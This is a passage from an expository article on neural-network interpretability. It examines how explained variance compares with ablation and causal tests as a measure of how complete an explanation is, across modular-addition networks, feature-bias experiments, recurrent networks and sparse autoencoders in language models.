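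The researchers fitted waves of the form $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ to the logits. The waves explained 57% of the variance in the reference network, 42% in the equalised one and 90% under deep feedback control. Yet in both the reference and equalised networks, the fitted waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. The equalised network itself was right on about 98% of these pairs, so the 58% of variance that the waves left unexplained was not necessary for correct answers.

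The unexplained part could still come from a second algorithm that also gives correct answers. Sager and colleagues checked this by comparing reference networks that started from different random weights. The unexplained parts of the networks' logits had a correlation of only 0.235, which is little evidence of a shared second computation. This comparison would not detect a computation found in only one network.

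A high figure would also have been limited evidence that the network uses rotation. If the fit can use every frequency, the waves can reproduce any logits that depend only on how far an answer is from the right one. In the $p = 5$ example, adding both frequencies gives exactly the logits of a network that only marks the right answer, and a lookup table could produce the same logits. Sager and colleagues therefore also examined the frequencies in the first layer's weights.

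They ranked the frequencies by their strength in these weights, then either kept only the strongest $k$ or removed only those $k$, and compared the results with those for frequencies chosen at random. Every number is equally common as an input, so a frequency's strength in the weights is proportional to the variance it adds to the neurons' inputs. The experiment therefore directly tests whether variance predicts ablation damage. The table gives test accuracy.

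| Network | Test | $k$ = 2 | $k$ = 4 | $k$ = 6 | $k$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Keep strongest | 23% | 57% | 86% | 100% |
| Reference | Keep random | 10% | 21% | 40% | 76% |
| Reference | Remove strongest | 83% | 44% | 19% | 2% |
| Reference | Remove random | 94% | 83% | 62% | 27% |
| Equalised | Keep strongest | 14% | 42% | 69% | 93% |
| Equalised | Keep random | 10% | 23% | 43% | 80% |
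| Equalised | Remove strongest | 91% | 73% | 46% | 10% |
| Equalised | Remove random | 94% | 87% | 71% | 32% |

Variance is a good guide here to which frequencies matter for accuracy. In both networks, for every $k$ from 2 to 14 and in every training run, keeping the $k$ strongest frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping $k$ random ones, and removing them reduced accuracy more. But the result would be easy to overstate without the random control. In the equalised network, keeping the ten strongest frequencies gives 93% accuracy, while keeping ten random ones gives 80%.

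How well the waves explain a network's logits does not determine how many frequencies the network needs. The waves explained far more of the logit variance with deep feedback control than with standard training, but recovering 95% of the full accuracy took more frequencies, an average of 9.3 compared with 6.7.

Ablating neurons gives less consistent results than ablating frequencies. In the reference network, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer had almost no outgoing weight. Starting with the smallest outgoing weights, the researchers could delete 62% of the neurons in this network before accuracy fell below 90%, but only 20% in the equalised network. When they instead deleted the neuron whose removal did the most damage at each step, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 neurons in the reference network and 61 in the equalised one. Someone who had only these curves might conclude that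 the two networks solve the task in different ways.

The choice of replacement value can also make an ablation result misleading. Sager and colleagues trained some networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately. Between 20 and 50 neurons in these networks were active on every input and added the same amount to all the logits. Setting these neurons to zero changed the logits a lot, which made them look important, but setting them to their mean changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

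### Clock or pizza?

A rival algorithm makes it possible to test how well explained variance can tell one computation from another. According to Sager and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues had found in 2023 that some networks add numbers in a different way, which they named the pizza algorithm. The rotation algorithm is the clock. For one frequency, the logits are

$$\text{clock: } \cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\!\big(\pi k(a-b)/p\big)\big|\,\cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big).$$

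If $a$ and $b$ are points on a unit circle, the extra factor is the distance from the centre to their midpoint. When $a$ and $b$ are close together, the factor is near 1 and the two algorithms give similar logits. When they are on opposite sides, the factor is near 0 and the pizza logits carry almost no information, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from each formula and fitted them with the waves of the other. Clock waves explained 81% of the variance of the pizza logits, and pizza waves explained 81% of the variance of the clock logits. A short calculation gives the same number. With one fitted coefficient, explained variance is the squared correlation between the two patterns. The extra factor has an average of about $2/\pi$ and a mean square of about $1/2$, and it varies independently of the shared cosine, so

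$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 0.81.$$

The result is the same in both directions because correlation is symmetric. A researcher who had considered only the clock could fit it to a pizza network, explain 81% of the variance, and take this as confirmation. The clock explained less variance in two of the three trained networks above, even though both use it.

Adding the pizza waves to a fit that already includes the clock waves distinguishes the algorithms. For artificial pizza logits, this raises the explained variance by 0.19, which is all the variance the clock waves left unexplained. For random noise, it raises the explained variance by 0.001, because a fit with more terms always explains a little more. In the trained networks, the clock waves left much of the variance unexplained, but adding the pizza waves never raised the explained variance by more than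 0.0012, so the pizza algorithm accounted for practically none of the remainder.

A second test uses the logit of the right answer, where the shared cosine is always 1. In a pizza network, this logit depends mainly on the difference between $a$ and $b$, so it should vary little among pairs with the same difference. Distance irrelevance is the logit's variability among such pairs, relative to its total variability. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network, and set the dividing line at 0.6. The three kinds of network scored between 0.976 and 0.990.

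### Larger networks

These tests could rule out the pizza algorithm because its formula was already known. Neither test would detect an unknown third algorithm. Still, knowing an algorithm makes the unexplained variance much easier to interpret. The clock algorithm predicts specific answers, so researchers can check whether the waves alone are enough to produce them. The waves were enough for addition but not for subtraction, and the explained variance of the logits alone would not reveal this difference.

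Larger networks lack several things that make this possible. Nanda and colleagues could run all 12,769 inputs, whereas a language model can receive far more texts than anyone could test. Trigonometry also gave them a short list of candidate directions. No such formula exists for most of what a language model does, so researchers have to learn the directions from the activations. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their two loss measures are specific to small networks on this task, and that larger models use more circuits for much harder problems.

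The controls are easier to apply to other networks than the algorithm is. In any network, researchers can compare their chosen directions with random ones, as Sager and colleagues did with frequencies. They can also generate the activations or outputs that a rival explanation predicts and measure how much of the variance in them their own explanation captures. If it captures 81%, then capturing 81% of the real network's variance is no reason to prefer their explanation to the rival.

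## Features that matter equally but differ in variance

Researchers can also test the two measures on networks whose required computations they chose in advance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several properties of each input through separate outputs. Each property, or feature, determined exactly one answer, so all of them mattered equally to the task. But the features accounted for very different shares of the activation variance, so an explanation could score high on explained variance and still leave out half of what such a network does.

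### An easy feature and a hard one

In the basic experiment, the input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were random and irrelevant to both features. The network was a stack of fully connected layers, with 64 neurons in the last layer before the outputs. By the end of training, it computed both features with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

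Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance due to a feature by fitting a linear regression that predicts the activations from that feature's value alone. They fitted the regression on one set of inputs and took the fraction of variance it explained on another set as the feature's share. They also made the features statistically independent, so that the same variance could not count toward two features.

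For a yes-or-no feature, the regression predicts one of two average activations. If the feature is present in a share $p$ of the inputs and $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages, the feature explains a variance of $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example where the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard feature explains around 5%. The average activations for a feature's two values are therefore about 3.2 times ($\sqrt{10}$) as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one. The network can still output both features reliably because its output weights can compensate. To separate the hard feature's two values as widely as the easy feature's, the output has to be about 3.2 times as sensitive to changes along the hard feature's direction as along the easy feature's.

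### What raises or lowers a feature's variance

The network mastered the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. The easy feature's large share of the variance therefore did not reflect how well the network had learned it.

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance. Another part comes from the fact that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute the exclusive-or of two bits as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each method produces different intermediate values, and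 a regression on the final answer misses some of their variance.

The researchers therefore repeated the regression with a separate indicator for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs, which captures any function of those inputs. The gap stayed large when the network had learned both features together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and sometimes the hard feature explained slightly more variance. This correction requires knowing in advance which inputs the feature depends on.

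A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, the network learned to output two easy and two hard features, and one of each pair was present in 50% of the inputs and the other in only 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common features of the same difficulty, although the network computed all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a common feature gets more updates during training, so the network learns it earlier. But some of the effect is arithmetic, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. The rare feature would therefore explain only 36% as much variance even if $\delta$ were equally long for both.

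In transformers that read a string of letters and reported eight features one after another, the features reported earlier generally had more variance in the last layer before the output. The order of the features varied at random across 128 training runs, so position caused the difference. In transformers trained on English sentences, variance depended on how many possible answers a feature had. The identity of the subject noun explained more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural.

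These tendencies have exceptions. Image networks without residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) represented an object's colour most strongly, and colour was the easiest feature to learn. ResNets, which have these connections, represented shape most strongly, although it was the slowest to learn. When the researchers reduced the task to yes-or-no labels and added other objects to the picture, colour and texture overtook shape in ResNets as well. In the fully connected networks, combining the Adam training method with moderate dropout eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. So there is no general formula for correcting a feature's variance for its difficulty.

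### What variance-based methods miss

Principal component analysis finds the easy feature before the hard one. In the fully connected networks, a plot of the top two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature, which appeared on the third component. In networks trained on the hard feature and two, three or four easy ones, the hard feature appeared on the fourth, fifth and sixth components, respectively.

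The keep-only test has the same bias if it keeps the components with the most variance. In one network, keeping two components left accuracy on the easy feature perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. The two-component explanation is therefore complete for the easy feature and useless for the hard one, although its average accuracy of 75% suggests that it partly explains both. When researchers instead removed the top components first, the hard feature survived the loss of more components than the easy one. Ablation can therefore detect differences that explained variance misses, but only if researchers measure the damage to each output separately.

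Regression can mislead people who compare a network with a brain or with another network. In the 50% and 5% example, a model that computes only the easy feature could predict over half of the variance. Adding the hard feature would raise this by about five percentage points, which looks like a small improvement even though it doubles the number of tasks the model can do.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their neurons. It measures the distance between each pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two lists of distances. By this measure, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard one. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy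 ones.

A related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), shows why this happens. CKA weights each component in proportion to the square of its variance. Suppose a network represents only two independent features, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. Its CKA is $10/\sqrt{10^2+1^2}$, or 0.995, with a network that represents only the easy feature, and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature. Angular Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit another, is less one-sided, with underlying similarity scores of 0.95 for the easy feature and 0.30 for the hard one.

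In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same difference using brain recordings from monkeys. They adjusted random data to maximise its similarity score with the recordings. Optimising for angular Procrustes captured the low-variance components much earlier than optimising for CKA. On one dataset, the CKA score came close to its maximum of 1, but a decoder still recovered less information about the task from the artificial data than from the recordings.

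Ignoring variance altogether would not solve the problem, because most low-variance directions in the penultimate layer are irrelevant to the answers. The two outputs can depend on at most two of the layer's 64 dimensions.

### Checking that the network uses the hard feature

A regression only shows that the activations carry a feature. To test whether the network uses it, Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted a multiple of the feature's difference vector $\delta$ from the activations, then ran the rest of the network. Shifting the activations along the easy feature's vector could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing any answer about the hard feature. Shifting them along the hard feature's vector flipped only the hard answers, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard answers flipped after a smaller shift than the easy ones, as expected,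 because the hard feature's two averages are closer together.

Ablating a direction removes information about the feature, whereas adding $\delta$ inserts false information, the spoofing that Li and Janson try to minimise. The shift can therefore show that a direction controls the answer even when ablation shows that the network does not depend on it. In the earlier network with two identical dog neurons, zeroing one has no effect, but switching it on for a picture of a cat changes the answer to "dog".

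The result is also less surprising because the penultimate layer has a linear readout. If $w$ holds the weights of one output, adding $\delta$ changes that output by $w \cdot \delta$, which equals the difference between the output's average with the feature and its average without it. This difference must be large for the feature's own output and should be close to zero for the output of an independent feature. Any feature that the network outputs accurately should therefore pass the test at this layer, however little variance it has. The test confirms that the hard feature's 5% is part of the computation, but a similar result in an earlier layer would be stronger evidence about how the network works.

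Causal tests do not settle whether an explanation is complete, either. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a low-variance feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause of the behaviour.

### The argument from encryption

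The 2025 paper uses homomorphic encryption to show how far a system's internal activity can diverge from what it computes. This kind of encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the same answer as doing the arithmetic on the original numbers. A system could therefore rely on a variable throughout a computation even though no weighted sum of its activations recovers that variable.

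The example proves that a computation does not need internal variables in a readable form, so failing to find a feature in the activations doesn't prove that the system doesn't use it. But it isn't evidence that trained networks encrypt anything. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that practical limits may push both brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats. A network with a linear readout must also have its answers in readable form by the last hidden layer.

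The argument is mainly a problem for interpreting directions rather than for measuring how much they cover. Directions that explain 100% of the variance in an encrypted system still contain everything the system uses, but nobody could describe what any of them means.

### When the readout avoids the largest components

In recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step, the relationship between variance and output can depend on the training setup. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2023) examines networks whose output is a weighted sum of their activity. The output weights point along the largest principal components of that activity in aligned networks and are nearly perpendicular to those components in oblique networks.

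The size of the output $z$ depends on the output weights $w$, the activity $a$ and the correlation $\rho$ between them:

$$|z| = |\rho|\,\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert a \rVert.$$

Suppose a network has 256 neurons with activity of about 1 each, so that $\lVert a \rVert$ is 16, and the task requires an output of 1. If $\lVert w \rVert$ is 1/16, $\rho$ has to be 1, and all the activity lies along the output weights. If $\lVert w \rVert$ is 1, $\rho$ has to be 1/16, and the share of the squared activity along the output weights is $\rho^2$, or about 0.4%.

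The researchers trained two such networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue. They then fitted a new linear readout to the top principal components.

| | Small output weights | Large output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Components that explain 90% of the activity's variance | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the output explained by the top 2 components | 99% | 0.5% |
| Components that explain 90% of the output | 2 | 8 |

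The explained variance of the activity is almost the same in both networks, but it predicts the output well in only one. In the oblique network, the activity along the top two components rotated in the same direction for both cues, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions.

The size of the output weights decides the outcome only if training includes noise. A network with large output weights could also keep its output small by keeping its activity very weak, but noise would swamp that activity. Schuessler and colleagues trained networks to produce a sine wave.

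| Initial output weights | Initial recurrent weights | Noise in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Weak or strong | With or without | Aligned |
| Large | Weak or strong | With | Oblique |
| Large | Strong | Without | "Lazy": activity barely changes from its untrained course, and the output is wrong after the training interval |
| Large | Weak | Without | "Marginal": activity is tiny, and adding noise destroys it |

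Standard software initializes networks with large output weights, so researchers who add noise to training will get oblique networks by default. The pattern held in five neuroscience tasks. The pattern does not directly explain the gap between easy and hard features, because the oblique solution occurs only in recurrent networks and the networks that showed this gap were not recurrent.

An oblique network still depends on its largest components. Schuessler and colleagues gave the network's activity a single shift, varying the direction but not the distance between trials, and let the network continue. A shift along the output weights caused a large immediate error that soon faded. A shift along the first principal component permanently changed the timing of the output, because the largest components carry the feedback that sustains the rhythm. The readout takes almost nothing directly from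 these components, so the 0.5% in the table greatly understates their importance, and explained variance is the better guide here.

High sensitivity can even cause low variance. When the output weights are large, a little noise along them causes a large error, so training creates a feedback loop that damps this noise. In all five tasks, the activity of oblique networks fluctuated less along the output weights than along random directions.

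Recordings from monkeys fall between the two extremes. When monkeys turned a hand pedal, the correlation between motor cortex activity and the weights that best predicted hand velocity was only 0.04 to 0.07. The correlation was 0.17 to 0.23 when they moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface, but the experimenters had typically chosen the interface's output weights to lie along the largest components, which would itself tend to raise the correlation.

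### When variance is a fair first guide

Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should stop analysing variance. The high-variance features in their networks did control the outputs, so an analysis that found them was correct but incomplete. Their experiments also deliberately made all features equally important, which may not be typical. They cite Fel and colleagues' study of ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex features still contributed. If the features with the most variance usually matter most, it is sensible to look at them first.

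In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show mathematically when the activations of linear networks with one hidden layer have to reflect the task. Many different weights give such a network the same outputs, and nearly any pattern of hidden activity is possible. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting performance on the task. The variance of such activations is little evidence of what the network computes.

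The freedom mostly disappears if the weights also minimise the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared readout weights. For activations centred on zero, the formulas of Braun and colleagues then imply that the variance along each principal component is proportional to the squared sensitivity, so the effect of ablating a component is proportional to its variance squared. If two components have variances of 3 and 1, the larger one explains 75% of the variance but accounts for 90% of the ablation effect. Explained variance therefore ranks the components correctly but underestimates how complete an explanation based on the top ones is.

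A linear network that met this condition would also give equal variance to two independent features that its outputs had to represent equally strongly. The tenfold gap between the easy and hard features shows how far an ordinary nonlinear network can be from this ideal. High accuracy does not show that a network is close to it, because Braun and colleagues prove that neither low error on new inputs nor robustness to noisy inputs forces the hidden activity to reflect the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does force this, so it would be more relevant to test before relying on variance.

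## Sparse autoencoders in language models

The networks in the last two sections had known tasks, so researchers could list the features to look for. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers learn the directions from its activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a long list of learned directions. Researchers usually judge it by explained variance and by loss recovered, a keep-only test that runs the language model on the rebuilt activations. The two measures often agree, but an SAE can score well on both without finding the true features.

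### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This can work if only a few features are active at a time, because directions that are not quite perpendicular then rarely interfere with one another. To find these directions, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation vector:

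$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, usually called a feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is its strength on this input. The ReLU lets most entries of $f$ be zero on any given input.

Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping few features active. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, give the standard loss as

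$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser but less accurate reconstruction. The penalty also makes active features too weak. Suppose an activation lies 3 units along a learned direction of length one. The strength that minimises $(3-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $3 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the reconstruction is 2.5 units long. Halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, so researchers either fix the length of the directions or include that length in the penalty.

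TopK autoencoders don't use the penalty. Instead, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero (Baker and Li, 2025, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*).

The list of directions, called a dictionary, usually has many more entries than the space has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so each dictionary had 32 features per dimension.

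In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, any 2,304 linearly independent directions can reconstruct every activation perfectly if all of them can be used at once. An SAE explains less than 100% of the variance because it uses only a few features per input, such as 160 in many of Korznikov and colleagues' tests. Its explained variance therefore depends on how well the encoder picks those features, and is hard to interpret without knowing how many are active.

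### Explained variance and loss recovered

The formula for explained variance given earlier also applies to SAEs, with averages over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. Baker and Li replace the mean square of the reconstruction error with its variance. The two versions give different results if the reconstruction is wrong by the same vector every time. If the activations have a total variance of 10 and the constant error has a squared length of 5, explained variance is 50% by the usual formula and 100% by Baker and Li's. The constant error may well affect the language model, so the 100% could be misleading.

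To measure loss recovered, researchers run the language model on ordinary text, replace $x$ with $\hat x$ at one layer and let the later layers continue. This is called splicing. They then calculate the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. The formula is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

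where $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after ablating the whole layer, usually by setting it to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than ablation scores 0%.

The score depends heavily on the ablation used as a baseline. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and splicing raises it to 3.3.

| Loss with the layer ablated | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 12 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
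| 3.6 | 50% |

The reconstruction is equally good in every row. It lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 26% on geometric average, which readers would not guess from "97% recovered".

The 97% is especially generous because a loss of 12 is worse than the 10.8 that comes from guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Much of the damage in the first row must therefore come from spoofing, the false information that zeros put into the model, and the SAE gets credit for avoiding it. Baker and Li use zero ablation as their baseline, as do Brzozowski and Chung. Mean ablation would usually be milder and give a lower score. The increase in loss, 0.3 in this example, needs no baseline, so it is better for comparing SAEs at different layers.

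### Errors of the same size can do different damage

Explained variance depends on the size of the error $e = \hat x - x$, while the damage from splicing in $\hat x$ also depends on the error's direction. With a linear readout $w$, the error changes the output by $w \cdot e$. If an error of the same length pointed in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the average squared change would be $\lVert w \rVert^2 \lVert e \rVert^2 / d$. If an SAE's errors change the output more than this, they lie along directions to which the output is unusually sensitive.

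In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. Explained variance is the same in both cases, but the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer.

However, a random direction is a weak baseline. Language model activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly consists of directions along which they hardly vary, which the model may never have learned to respond to. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used random changes that better matched the spread of real activations, and the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. Explained variance still understates the damage from SAE errors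 compared with unstructured noise, but these errors may not be of a special kind.

SAE errors have structure. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs did poorly on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones. The half of the error that a linear function could not predict caused a roughly proportional share of the increase in loss. If an SAE explains 90% of the variance, the missing 10% is therefore not just noise and can include things that the model uses.

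Dan Braun and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the language model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Standard SAEs needed more than twice as many active features per token to maintain the same model performance. This suggests that standard SAEs use many of their features to reconstruct variance that the later layers hardly use.

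Training on the output has the same drawback as the completeness score. The SAE can produce any activations that lead to the right output, even if the later layers process them differently from the originals. Dan Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version that was penalized for changing the later layers' activations. It needed about as few active features as the version trained on the output alone.

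The two measures can also favour different training methods when the SAEs are otherwise similar. Brzozowski and Chung tested a constraint that fixes the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions at 1. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on Pythia 160M, another small language model, with a penalty that gradually approached a count of the active features. The constraint raised explained variance at most sparsity levels, but at the highest sparsity levels, SAEs without it recovered marginally more of the loss. Because that difference was so small, this is only weak evidence that the measures disagree.

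In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) changed how much each direction counts during training by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that every principal component has variance 1. In the earlier layer with variances of 100, 4 and 1, an SAE that leaves out the third component loses about 1% of the variance before whitening and a third of it afterwards. Whitening would help in this case because that component accounted for 90% of the effect on the output. But whitening gives the same weight to a low-variance component that doesn't affect the output.

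In tests on language models, whitening slightly reduced reconstruction quality but improved the SAEs' scores for isolating recognisable concepts in single features or small groups. A researcher who chose SAEs by explained variance would have rejected the ones that scored better at isolating concepts.

### From explained variance to preserved information

Researchers can easily move from explained variance to a claim about information. For example, in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a network to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families, with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last layer of features has 768 channels at each of 49 image positions. An SAE with 8,192 features explained 99.78% of the variance in these activations, and Sharma infers that it "preserves most of the information" in them.

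The inference is reasonable if information means variance, but the classifier may depend on the remaining 0.22% of the variance. Some of the aircraft families differ only in subtle details, which may contribute little to the variance. Sharma also does not give the number of active features, and high explained variance is easy to reach with hundreds of them.

The classifier also averages each image's 49 vectors before choosing a family. Suppose that differences between these averages make up a tenth of the total variance. For the same explained variance, the SAE's error could amount to 2.2% of the variance that the classifier can use if the error is the same at all 49 positions of an image, or only 0.045% if the errors at different positions are independent and mostly cancel.

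Splicing in the reconstructions would show whether the classifier still works. Sharma ran the classifier on unaltered reconstructions, but only as a baseline for ablating single features, and the paper doesn't give the classifier's accuracy on them.

The single-feature ablations also can't show how much the 8,192 features leave out together. Sharma picked eight features with recognisable meanings, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. Setting a feature to zero across the whole image lowered the correct family's score by an average of 0.098 and never changed the prediction. Blurring the area around the patch lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for blurring a random area of the same size. Blurring removes everything visible in that area, while the ablation removes one feature and leaves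 any others that carry similar evidence. The results suggest that no single feature was decisive.

### High scores without the true features

Even a perfect reconstruction can misidentify the features. Cui and colleagues give an example in which a network stores three features in two dimensions. Feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the network's activation is

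$$x = (0.5,\; 1.0 - 0.8) = (0.5,\; 0.2).$$

An SAE whose directions exactly match all three features assigns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 to features 1, 2 and 3. It reconstructs the activation perfectly for this and every other input, so explained variance and loss recovered are both 100%. But it makes feature 1 look strongest when feature 2 is, and it misses feature 3.

The fault in this example lies in the network rather than the SAE, because the activation contains only the difference between features 2 and 3. The later layers can't recover the original strengths from this layer either, so an explanation of what they receive from it can describe the difference without omitting anything. Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when features are so sparse that two are almost never active together.

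Korznikov and colleagues ran the experiment described earlier, in which SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 true features. Their artificial activations had 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once and all features equally common. They gave the SAEs the right number of features and the right sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if any learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Of the four types of SAE they tested, only TopK succeeded, recovering 99.9% of the features.

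In a more realistic setting, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three types recovered 7–9%, so explained variance did not distinguish the best type from the rest.

Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were common. When features are independent, each one's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active. The most common feature in this setting contributes nearly 20,000 times as much as the rarest, and the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance. Training for explained variance therefore does little to make an SAE learn the rest.

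Real language models have no list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B with 160 active features. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without altering others.

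| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones and that current measures cannot certify meaningful features, but the first conclusion is too strong for explained variance. Keeping the directions near their random start raised the unexplained variance by nearly half, from 14.8% to 21.5%. In 30 comparisons across several layers and models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, were significantly better at probing in 21, and were significantly better at editing in 20. Explained variance was therefore the best of these three measures at telling trained SAEs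 from partly random ones.

The language model's loss was less sensitive to the difference between trained SAEs and partly random ones. When Korznikov and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, SAEs with random directions or a random encoder did only modestly worse than trained ones. SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting values came close to fully trained standard ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

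These near-random directions can still partly match true features. In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of such a direction matching a given feature exactly is practically zero, but this doesn't rule out partial matches. When they raised the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95, which limits similarity with a feature to about 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691. The probing and editing scores fell less, to 0.637 and 0.681.

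The trained SAEs may not have moved much further from their random start. One reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, when most of its directions were still close to where they began, and finished at 0.86.

### Benchmarks beyond reconstruction

Researchers can learn little about features from reconstruction alone, so they have added other tests. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, which combines several of these tests with measures of reconstruction. They compared over 200 SAEs and found that improvements in reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the other tests. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating related concepts.

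The additional tests have problems too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of them. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, then compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. Two of the benchmarks ablate SAE features and measure the effect on a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations:

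- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as gender when predicting a profession. It ablates the features most closely associated with the clue and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the features that matter most to the probe for one class and measures whether that probe suffers more than the probes for similar classes.

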